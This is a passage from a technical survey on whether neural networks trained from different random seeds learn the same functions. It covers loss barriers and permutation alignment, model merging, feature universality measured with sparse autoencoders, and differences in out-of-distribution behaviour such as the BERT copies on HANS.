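Theus and colleagues extend weight matching to these symmetries. They match heads by comparing the products of their matrices, which the invertible maps don't affect, and find the rotation with the Procrustes method. They then refine the alignment through learned matching. At each step, they mix the two networks in a random proportion between 40% and 60%, measure the mixture's loss on training data, and adjust the alignment to lower that loss without changing the function of either original network.

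They tested this on small vision transformers (ViTs) from four seeds and on two six-layer GPT-2-style language models, all trained from scratch. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
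| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching had already found nearly the final order of the heads and hidden units. Learned matching improved on it mainly through small corrections to the rotation. These corrections removed the remaining barrier between the vision transformers, so a barrier that remains after one method is applied may be due to the method rather than the networks.

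### Published models with up to seven billion weights

In June 2026, Li and Shen applied a similar method to much larger published models that others had trained (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). They transform both networks rather than just one, and they train on weighted averages of the two networks from the whole line between them. They prove that transforming both networks allows no new alignments, so they attribute the improvement to an easier search.

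| Pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, two ImageNet classifiers | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 160M, with and without duplicate texts | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 1B, with and without duplicate texts | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B, with and without duplicate texts | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace 1.8B, trained on different text collections | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B and its "Twin" | 8.10 | 1.53 |

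Li and Shen describe the barrier of 0.18 at 160 million weights as near zero. It means that perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 20% higher at the worst point on the line than at the ends. They also call the barriers between billion-weight models small, but OLMo-7B's perplexity rises from about 11 at either end to 52 in the middle. With alignment, ImageNet accuracy stays above 69% along the ViT-L path, compared with about 0.1% near the middle without it. That is still a large drop from the two original networks, which score 85.8% and 83.0%.

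The language results also depend on the test text. Li and Shen used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both to train the alignment and to measure the barriers. The two 160-million-weight Pythia models have perplexities of 71 and 65 on it. Perplexity falls to 45 one tenth of the way along the line, then rises to a peak of 82. Since some mixtures perform much better than both originals, the results suggest that training the alignment partly adapted the line to WikiText.

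Performance on other tasks dropped sharply. For the one-billion-weight Pythia models, accuracy fell from 84% to 64% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and from 71% to 56% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing would score 50%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere.

These networks may also not have been fully independent. Li and Shen call them independently trained but don't state whether the two models in a pair started from the same random weights. The high barriers before alignment don't show that the starting weights differed, because Frankle and colleagues found similarly severe barriers between copies that shared only their initial weights. The models also differ in more than their seeds. At each size, one of the two Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, and at the two smaller ViT sizes, only one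 model in each pair had first trained on a larger image collection. The experiments by Theus and colleagues are therefore clearer evidence about the effect of seeds, although their models are far smaller.

### Networks trained with different optimisers

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained small GPT-2-style models with either AdamW or Muon. After alignment, pairs trained with the same optimiser still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on the straight path between them, across five text collections. Adding one trained bend to the path lowered the barriers to 0.06 or less.

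A path with one bend also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, with the loss between 3.48 and 3.55 at every reported point. The two optimisers had still produced measurably different weights. In one layer, a measure of how many directions the weight matrix strongly acts on rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. The bend is itself a trained set of weights, so a bent path is weaker evidence of similarity than a straight one with no barrier.

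Zhang and colleagues also built a network with two hidden units for which such a path can't exist. With suitable data and settings, AdamW and Muon tend to find separate groups of perfect solutions, and any path from one group to the other reaches a loss of at least 1/2. Solutions from the same optimiser are connected once their units are put in matching order. Like the two-unit version of |x|, this network has no spare units that could provide a path around the high loss.

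### Two networks side by side in one average

In 2025 experiments, Ito and colleagues averaged independently trained networks without matching any units, and found that accuracy improved steadily as the networks became wider. This undermines the idea that a straight line without a barrier shows that two networks have learned the same thing. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint, averaged over three pairs.

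| Networks | Drop without reordering | Drop after weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16 times normal width, MNIST | 0.5 points | None |
| Fully connected, 16 times normal width, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, 16 times normal width, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, 32 times normal width, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. The drops in accuracy varied considerably between pairs of networks, so the comparison with weight matching is imprecise, but the averages clearly worked without weight matching. They also kept high accuracy when the experimenters randomly shuffled the units beforehand, which would have ruined any average that depended on matching units.

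The explanation is that each network uses only a small part of its width, and the two parts hardly overlap. Suppose two networks have four hidden units each. One computes |x| with units 1 and 2, and the other computes x with units 3 and 4:

- |x| has incoming weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 1, 0, 0);
- x has incoming weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and outgoing weights (0, 0, 1, −1).

Averaging the weights gives a network that outputs ¼|x| + ¼x. It computes both original functions side by side, each scaled by ¼ because averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights. Its output is half that of an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs.

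The same thing can happen in deeper networks. Let hᴬ and hᴮ be the two networks' activations in one layer, and Wᴬ and Wᴮ their weights into the next. If the mixed network's activations are λhᴬ + (1 − λ)hᴮ, the next layer receives

λ²Wᴬhᴬ + (1 − λ)²Wᴮhᴮ + λ(1 − λ)(Wᴬhᴮ + Wᴮhᴬ).

The last term is interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's activations. It disappears if Wᴬhᴮ and Wᴮhᴬ are both zero, a condition that Ito and colleagues call reciprocal orthogonality. A further condition is that relu treats the two signals as if they were separate, so that relu(a + b) = relu(a) + relu(b). This holds at any unit where one of the signals is zero. If both conditions hold in every layer and there are no biases, the mixed network's output at layer ℓ is

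f_ℓ(x; λθᴬ + (1 − λ)θᴮ) = λ^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θᴬ) + (1 − λ)^ℓ f_ℓ(x; θᴮ).

Midway between the weights of two four-layer networks, the final scores are one eighth of the ensemble's average scores. This scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but it lowers the network's confidence, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a fitted constant before calculating the loss, and the barrier is close to zero only after this correction.

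Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. As width increased, interference fell and the averaged network's final scores became almost proportional to the ensemble's. But most of the experiments used strong weight decay, which leaves many units nearly inactive. When Ito and colleagues reduced it to a thirtieth of that strength, both conditions failed in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and large barriers returned.

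### Merging networks that learned different tasks

A sequel from November 2026, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, produces the same effect in narrower networks by choosing a permutation that reduces interference. For each hidden layer, it looks for the reordering P that minimises the average over inputs of

‖WᴬPhᴮ‖² + ‖WᴮPᵀhᴬ‖².

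Weight matching pairs units with similar weights, while this method tries to keep each network's active units from interfering with the other's. On CIFAR-10, it worked for VGG-11 networks of normal width, which had a mean accuracy of 86.7%. Averaging their weights directly gave 60.9%, averaging after weight matching gave 80.4%, and averaging after the new permutations gave about 87%. Finding a permutation that removes a barrier therefore doesn't prove that the paired units serve the same function.

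Ito and colleagues also used the method to combine networks trained on different data, one on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other on the clothes of Fashion-MNIST, each with 512 units per hidden layer. After reordering the units of one network, they added the two sets of weights instead of averaging them. Adding avoids the shrinkage because both networks keep their full weights. In the four-unit example, adding gives exactly |x| + x.

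The merged network still has only ten outputs, so the same output stands for the digit 0 and for T-shirts. Its scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the ensemble's, and the two had similar accuracy. In another test, each of the two networks had learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The merged ResNet-20, at 16 times the normal width, reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble. In all of these tests, weight matching did worse than averaging the networks without aligning them.

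The success of merging a network that recognises digits with one that recognises clothes depends on the merged network having enough capacity for both tasks. It can't be due to the two networks having learned the same function, because they have no task in common.

### What a barrier says about function

Two explanations can account for a low barrier between independently trained networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) proposes that, for matched networks, each layer of the mixture outputs a weighted average of the two original layers' outputs, with weights λ and 1 − λ. In the side-by-side explanation, the weights at layer ℓ are λ^ℓ and (1 − λ)^ℓ. At the midpoint, both explanations predict vectors with the same direction, so cosine similarity can't be used to distinguish them. The predictions differ clearly away from the midpoint. With 90% of one network in the mixture, the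 ratio between the two networks' contributions at layer 3 is 9 to 1 under the first explanation and 729 to 1 under the second.

A simpler check is to shuffle one network's units at random and average again. If accuracy collapses, the average depended on the order of the units; if it doesn't, the two networks probably coexist in the average without their units corresponding.

Two networks can give different answers even when their units truly match, as in the connected copies that Frankle and colleagues studied. An ensemble can benefit from this disagreement, because one network's correct answer sometimes outweighs the other's mistake.

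A high barrier is also inconclusive, because the networks may be too narrow, the search may have missed the right permutation, or the alignment may have left out a symmetry. Barriers can still be informative when the networks share a training recipe. Among fine-tuned text classifiers, for example, they separate models that generalise differently. A developer who wants to average two networks should measure the barrier on data similar to what the merged network will receive.

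## Comparing learned features and circuits

To find out whether two networks compute their answers in the same way, researchers look for parts that do the same job in both. A part can be a single unit, a feature (a direction in a representation that stands for some property of the input) or a circuit (a group of connected parts that carries out one step of the computation). Scores that compare whole layers, such as CKA, can't show which parts match.

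In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that the same features and circuits form in many different networks. Interpretability researchers call this universality, and they rely on it when they apply an explanation of one network to others.

### Matching single units

Researchers can match units by their activity, as in the activation matching used to align weights. They run both networks on the same inputs and correlate every unit in one layer with every unit in the same layer of the other network. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit still matches a copy of itself whose activations are ten times as large.

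The experimenter can then give each unit its best partner, even if several units share one, or look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. One-to-one pairing can leave some units with poor partners. For example, if one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to pair with an almost unrelated unit.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) reports on four networks based on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random weights. The networks' accuracies lay between 58.65% and 58.84%, but their units matched much less closely. In a comparison of two of the networks, 17% of the units in the first convolutional layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Other units, especially in the first layer, had nearly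 perfect counterparts.

A unit without a partner may still correspond to a small group of units. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activity from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, the predictions used an average of 2.5 units and had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37 without the penalty. In the first layer, they used an average of 4.7 units, and the penalty raised the error from 0.17 to about 0.24. In these two layers, small groups of units carry much the same information in both networks but divide it up differently. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

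### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. They correlated activity over 100 million tokens. A neuron with tens of thousands of possible partners will find a fairly good one by luck, so they subtracted a baseline, which is the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

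excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

They called a neuron universal if this exceeded 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.35 clearly has a counterpart, but its excess of 0.45 falls below the cut-off. The neurons that did qualify tended to match well in every seed. On average, their best correlation was only about 0.1 higher in the closest model than in the furthest.

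Most universal neurons have an obvious role. Some respond to a single letter each (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and others respond to medical text or to a position in the document.

Models trained from different seeds can also share an overall organisation of neurons, even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart in the other models. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become common after the middle layers. In the last layers, neurons that lower such probabilities predominate.

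### Two sources of disagreement between features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so two models could share a feature that is spread over many neurons, and unit matching would miss it. Sparse autoencoders can find such features. They are small networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Each feature is a direction that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as percentages.

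The autoencoder has random initial weights of its own, so two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same model. This creates two questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Do autoencoders agree?** Train several autoencoders with different seeds on one model. Any disagreement comes from the tool, because the model is the same.
- **Do models share features?** Train an autoencoder on each of two models. Disagreement can come from the models, the tool or both.

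The matching method also depends on whether the features come from one model or two. In a single model, feature directions lie in the same space, so experimenters compare them by cosine similarity and usually count 0.7 or higher as a match. Two models have different internal spaces, so experimenters either correlate the features' activity on the same texts or first fit a map from one space to the other.

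### Several autoencoders on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired features one-to-one with the assignment method that weight matching uses for units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ran a similar test on Gemini's text embedding model with dictionaries of three sizes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a tiny dictionary to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types. The figures below all measure agreement between autoencoders, and none compares two models.

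| Model | Features in the dictionary | Share that match between autoencoder seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The tool therefore accounts for disagreement of 8% in the smallest Gemini dictionary, 45% in the largest one tested this way, and 70% in the Llama dictionary. The rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, which required both a feature's input weights and its direction to match. They also found that using more features at once lowers agreement, and the largest Gemini dictionary used 64 features per text instead of 32.

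They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's representations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret, so any single autoencoder probably misses real patterns.

Peng and colleagues read similar results more optimistically. As the Gemini dictionaries grow, a smaller share of their features match, but the number that match rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. As the theory predicts, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. Both readings can be right if common features are reproducible and most of the features that fail to match are rarer ones.

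### What the unstable features do

Low agreement is less of a problem if the features that fail to reappear hardly matter. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of one GPT-2 model, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

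The experimenters removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The experimenters chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

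Even the unstable features, as a group, occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. Li and colleagues found something similar for small groups of units. Suppose a model represents some property as a position in a plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is then 60° from the nearest one in the other autoencoder, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match even though both autoencoders cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

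The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. The main experiment used one that keeps a fixed number of features active. An older type, which penalises total activity, had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it captured 83% of the variance in the representations instead of 89%. A more reproducible dictionary can thus be less accurate. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

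The same autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced mostly unstable features, though many still had convincing automatically generated explanations. Checking whether features are reproducible therefore helps identify those that only look meaningful.

Match rates also depend on the similarity threshold and the autoencoders' initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) required a cosine similarity above 0.9 and found that only 19.8% of features matched between seeds after about 200 million training vectors. The figure was 30.0% for two autoencoders that shared their initial weights but differed in data order. Anyone comparing published autoencoders should therefore check that they didn't start from the same seed, since shared initial weights can raise the match rate.

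### Features in two different models

Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries of 131,072 features from two embedding models, Gemini's and Nvidia's Nemotron. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had activity that correlated at 0.7 or more with that of a feature in the other dictionary over the same texts. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 did, or 21%. The shared features included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

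Some of the other 92% of features probably went unmatched because of the autoencoders, rather than because only one model has them. Two autoencoders trained on the same Gemini model disagreed on 45% of features at a quarter of this dictionary size, so even identical models would fall well short of a full match. The exact share due to the autoencoders is unknown, because Peng and colleagues report no same-model comparison at this size and used correlation here instead of cosine similarity.

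One way around the problem is to train a single dictionary for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses trained adapters to map the representations of four language models into a shared space, and fits one autoencoder there. For each input, the autoencoder keeps the 32 most active features. When two models processed the same input, they shared about 24 of their 32 features, or 59% to 61% of the features active in either model. A fifth model, OLMo, did equally well, although the autoencoder had not been trained on it. Disagreement between dictionaries can't affect these figures, but the adapters may create some of the similarity, as a connecting layer can in stitching.

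A rotation may be enough to align the representations of models that differ only in seed. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70m seed to the representations of another. It reconstructed them less accurately than a constant vector would. After a single fitted rotation, the share of variance it captured was within 2.5 percentage points of the share it captured on its own model. This fits the rotation symmetry of Transformers, but rare features could still differ because they contribute little to total variance. McCann also reports that 98% of the feature directions matched before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the fitted rotation looking random. A shared starting point for the autoencoders might explain the match.

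A conclusion about a network can be stable even when the dictionary of features learned from it is not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised causal effects were inside the networks was stable when the networks themselves were trained with different seeds.

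### Two algorithms for modular addition

Small networks trained on arithmetic give the clearest evidence that networks can compute the same answers in different ways. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 when there are twelve hours. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in settings or initial weights can lead networks trained on this task to learn different algorithms, two of which they named Clock and Pizza.

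Both place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°.

- **Clock** adds the angles. The total is 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The network has to multiply coordinates to do this, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
- **Pizza** averages the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of 225°, halfway between them, and doubling that angle again gives 450°, or 90°.

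The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 7 and 1, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use Pizza therefore need several circles, each with a different step between consecutive numbers, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on all of them.

This leaves a measurable trace. If a candidate answer is at angle γ, one circle contributes these scores:

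Clock: cos(α + β − γ)

Pizza: |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ)

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but only Pizza's depends on the difference between the inputs. Comparing the full scores could reveal this dependence, but testing accuracy would not.

The two algorithms still have much in common, since both rely on circles. Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader class of such tasks in 2023 and called their evidence on universality mixed. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learned, but which of these circuits a given network learned was arbitrary.

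### Attention heads and stages of training

In larger models, researchers have mostly compared what parts do and when they appear. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) looked for attention heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in one layer began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model got better at separating the meanings. Disabling these heads made the model worse at this. The model had nearly reached its final performance by step 2,000 of 143,000.

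Rivière and Trott report reproducing this developmental analysis across all the random seeds of the 14-million-weight model. The timing also fits the PolyPythias results, in which agreement between seeds' answers peaked near step 1,000. The recurring heads in this small model may be fairly simple, though. They worked poorly when other words separated the cue from the ambiguous word, so they may partly work by attending to whatever came just before.

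*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared the large-scale organisation of four training runs of a language model, each with a different random seed. The model had three million weights and 16 attention heads. The researchers made small random changes to one head's weights at a time and measured how the loss on each token varied with the overall loss. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, which they used to draw a two-dimensional map of the tokens.

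In all four seeds, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces, tended to occupy the same parts of the map, and the maps developed similarly during training. Wang and colleagues note some differences between seeds, and their comparison is mainly visual. A single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation in the main model at the end of training, so much of the maps' overall shape reflects one common pattern. The result is evidence that heads in a very small model divide their work similarly across seeds, but it doesn't show that each head has a counterpart in the other seeds.

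### How far features are universal

Universality does not hold for single neurons in general, since most have no close counterpart even in a model that differs only in its random seed. Networks trained on the same task also do not always use the same algorithm, although the counterexamples come from very small networks. The evidence for universality is better for common features, the subspaces that groups of units or features occupy, and the broad order in which abilities appear.

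It is still unclear whether independently trained models learn the same rare features. When two large dictionaries are trained on the same model, a rare feature in one is often missing from the other, so its absence from a second model's dictionary is weak evidence that the second model lacks it. A fairer test would train two autoencoders on each of two models and compare the match rate between models with the rate within each model, using the same dictionary size, matching method and threshold. If 50% of features match within each model and 45% match between them, differences between the models account for only about five percentage points of the 55% that fail to match.

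## Comparing behaviour on unfamiliar data

Two networks that compute the same answers in different ways may disagree on inputs unlike their training data, called out-of-distribution data. Testing on these inputs can reveal differences that an ordinary test set misses, but the result depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter chooses.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a network must learn to tell two classes apart, and every training image shows either a red square or a blue circle. The network can use colour or shape, and either rule gives a perfect score on the training images and on any test images like them. Given a blue square, a network that uses colour puts it with the circles, while one that uses shape puts it with the squares. The training data don't favour either rule, so the random seed may determine which one a network learns.

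This is underspecification, like the choice between relu(x) and |x| when all the training inputs are positive. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish it from cases where the wrong rule scores best on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in one set of photographs, so a classifier scored best by looking for ink. Every network trained on those photographs should fail in much the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, some training runs fail and others don't, so the evidence for it is the spread in performance between runs, not a fall in the average.

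Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a rate of 0.2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second.

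*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes a formal measure of underspecification. Among all the functions an architecture can express, it considers the largest set whose members have low loss on familiar data but give different answers from one another on almost all unfamiliar inputs. The degree of underspecification is the fraction of all those functions that belong to this set. The definition is hard to apply literally, since three models can't all give different answers to a yes-or-no question. In practice, underspecification means that accuracy on familiar data can't identify the best model for unfamiliar data without some further assumption.

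In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 networks, differing only in seed, to steer through a maze to a yellow line. They then gave each network a choice between two new objects. Most networks preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as if they had learned to look for colour. When the line was green instead of red, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

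The explanation is that computers store yellow as a combination of red and green, so a network can find a yellow line using only the red part of the image or only the green part. A network that uses the red part can't detect a green line properly, so it goes to the gem. In a simpler maze with a black background, networks split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the red line and the yellow gem. The experimenters had started with two candidate rules, colour and shape, but the networks used others.

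### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

On new MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 examples, every copy got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

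The experimenters then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on five types of sentence pair for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
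|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The copies varied widely on the first four types, but nearly always failed on passives. On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, they scored between 93% and 98%. An unfamiliar test therefore doesn't always produce a large spread in scores.

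All 100 copies began with the same pretrained BERT weights, so they were not independently trained. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier added on top. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

### Photographs, medical images and gender shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five larger BERT models from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times on each of two tasks. They measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed the share of women in those occupations in the United States.

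In the first task, rating how similar two sentences are, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' ordinary test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. In the second, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The ordinary scores barely predicted which models relied most on gender. Part of the variation came from the pretraining seed.

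The same team tested two kinds of image classifier on altered ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings and positions. They trained 50 ResNet-50s from scratch and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
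|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

We can use the formula √(D/2n), given earlier for familiar data, to check whether the larger spreads are due to chance. If the ResNet-50s made independent errors on the pixelated versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, their accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 0.18 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 2.4 points, so some of these networks are better than others at recognising pixelated objects.

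Still, most of these spreads are small compared with the fall in average accuracy. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' average accuracy by 56 points, and choosing a good seed would recover only a few of them.

The medical results are similar but come from only ten fine-tuned models per task. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of them were equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in calibration on the new one. Models that classify skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, though sampling noise could explain most of that variation, except perhaps for one skin type.

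### Loss barriers between strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found signs of these differences in the models' weights. They compared the five of McCoy's 100 copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. They measured loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the copies' weights. Loss stayed low between copies from the same group, but tended to rise partway between a good copy and a bad one.

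To sort all the copies into clusters, they used the convexity gap, which is the highest loss barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The line as a whole has no barrier, because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. But the part between the two dips has a barrier of 0.2, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

The clusters depended only on familiar data, yet they predicted performance on HANS. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts that rely on some information about sentence structure. Clusters also predicted how models trained to spot duplicate questions performed when words were reordered. As training continued, models near the middle of a cluster moved deeper into it, while some near the edge switched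 clusters. Longer training therefore won't necessarily correct a model that has learned a poor rule.

The two MNLI clusters also differed in accuracy on familiar data, so the barriers may partly reflect that difference. The method relies on the models sharing a pretrained starting point, because independently trained networks usually have high barriers between them anyway.

### When familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

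Other experiments suggest that unfamiliar data causes much less trouble. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each pair of familiar and shifted test sets, it plotted the models' accuracy on one set against their accuracy on the other and fitted a straight line.

The accuracies were first converted to a bell-curve scale, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, accuracy on familiar data often predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data almost perfectly. Across 1,060 CIFAR-10 models, it explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a new set of images collected in much the same way, and 99.0% for images with added fog. For satellite photographs from later years, scored on the worst-performing region, the figure was 98.4%.

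These figures come from models of widely differing quality, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. Suppose the converted scores on shifted data have a standard deviation of 0.5. A line that explains 99% of the variance leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 2 percentage points for models near 50% accuracy. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds could differ by that much and still fit the line this closely, but not by 66 points, as the BERT copies did.

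WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, gives more direct evidence of how much repeated runs differ. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on familiar data. These averages exclude two datasets whose shifted scores depend on small groups within the test data. In one of them, a set of online comments, the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 points. Some figures come from as few as three runs, which is too few to measure the spread well.

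Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples that may contain tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from hospitals seen in training scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged ten runs of each type of model, so the random seed wasn't the only cause.

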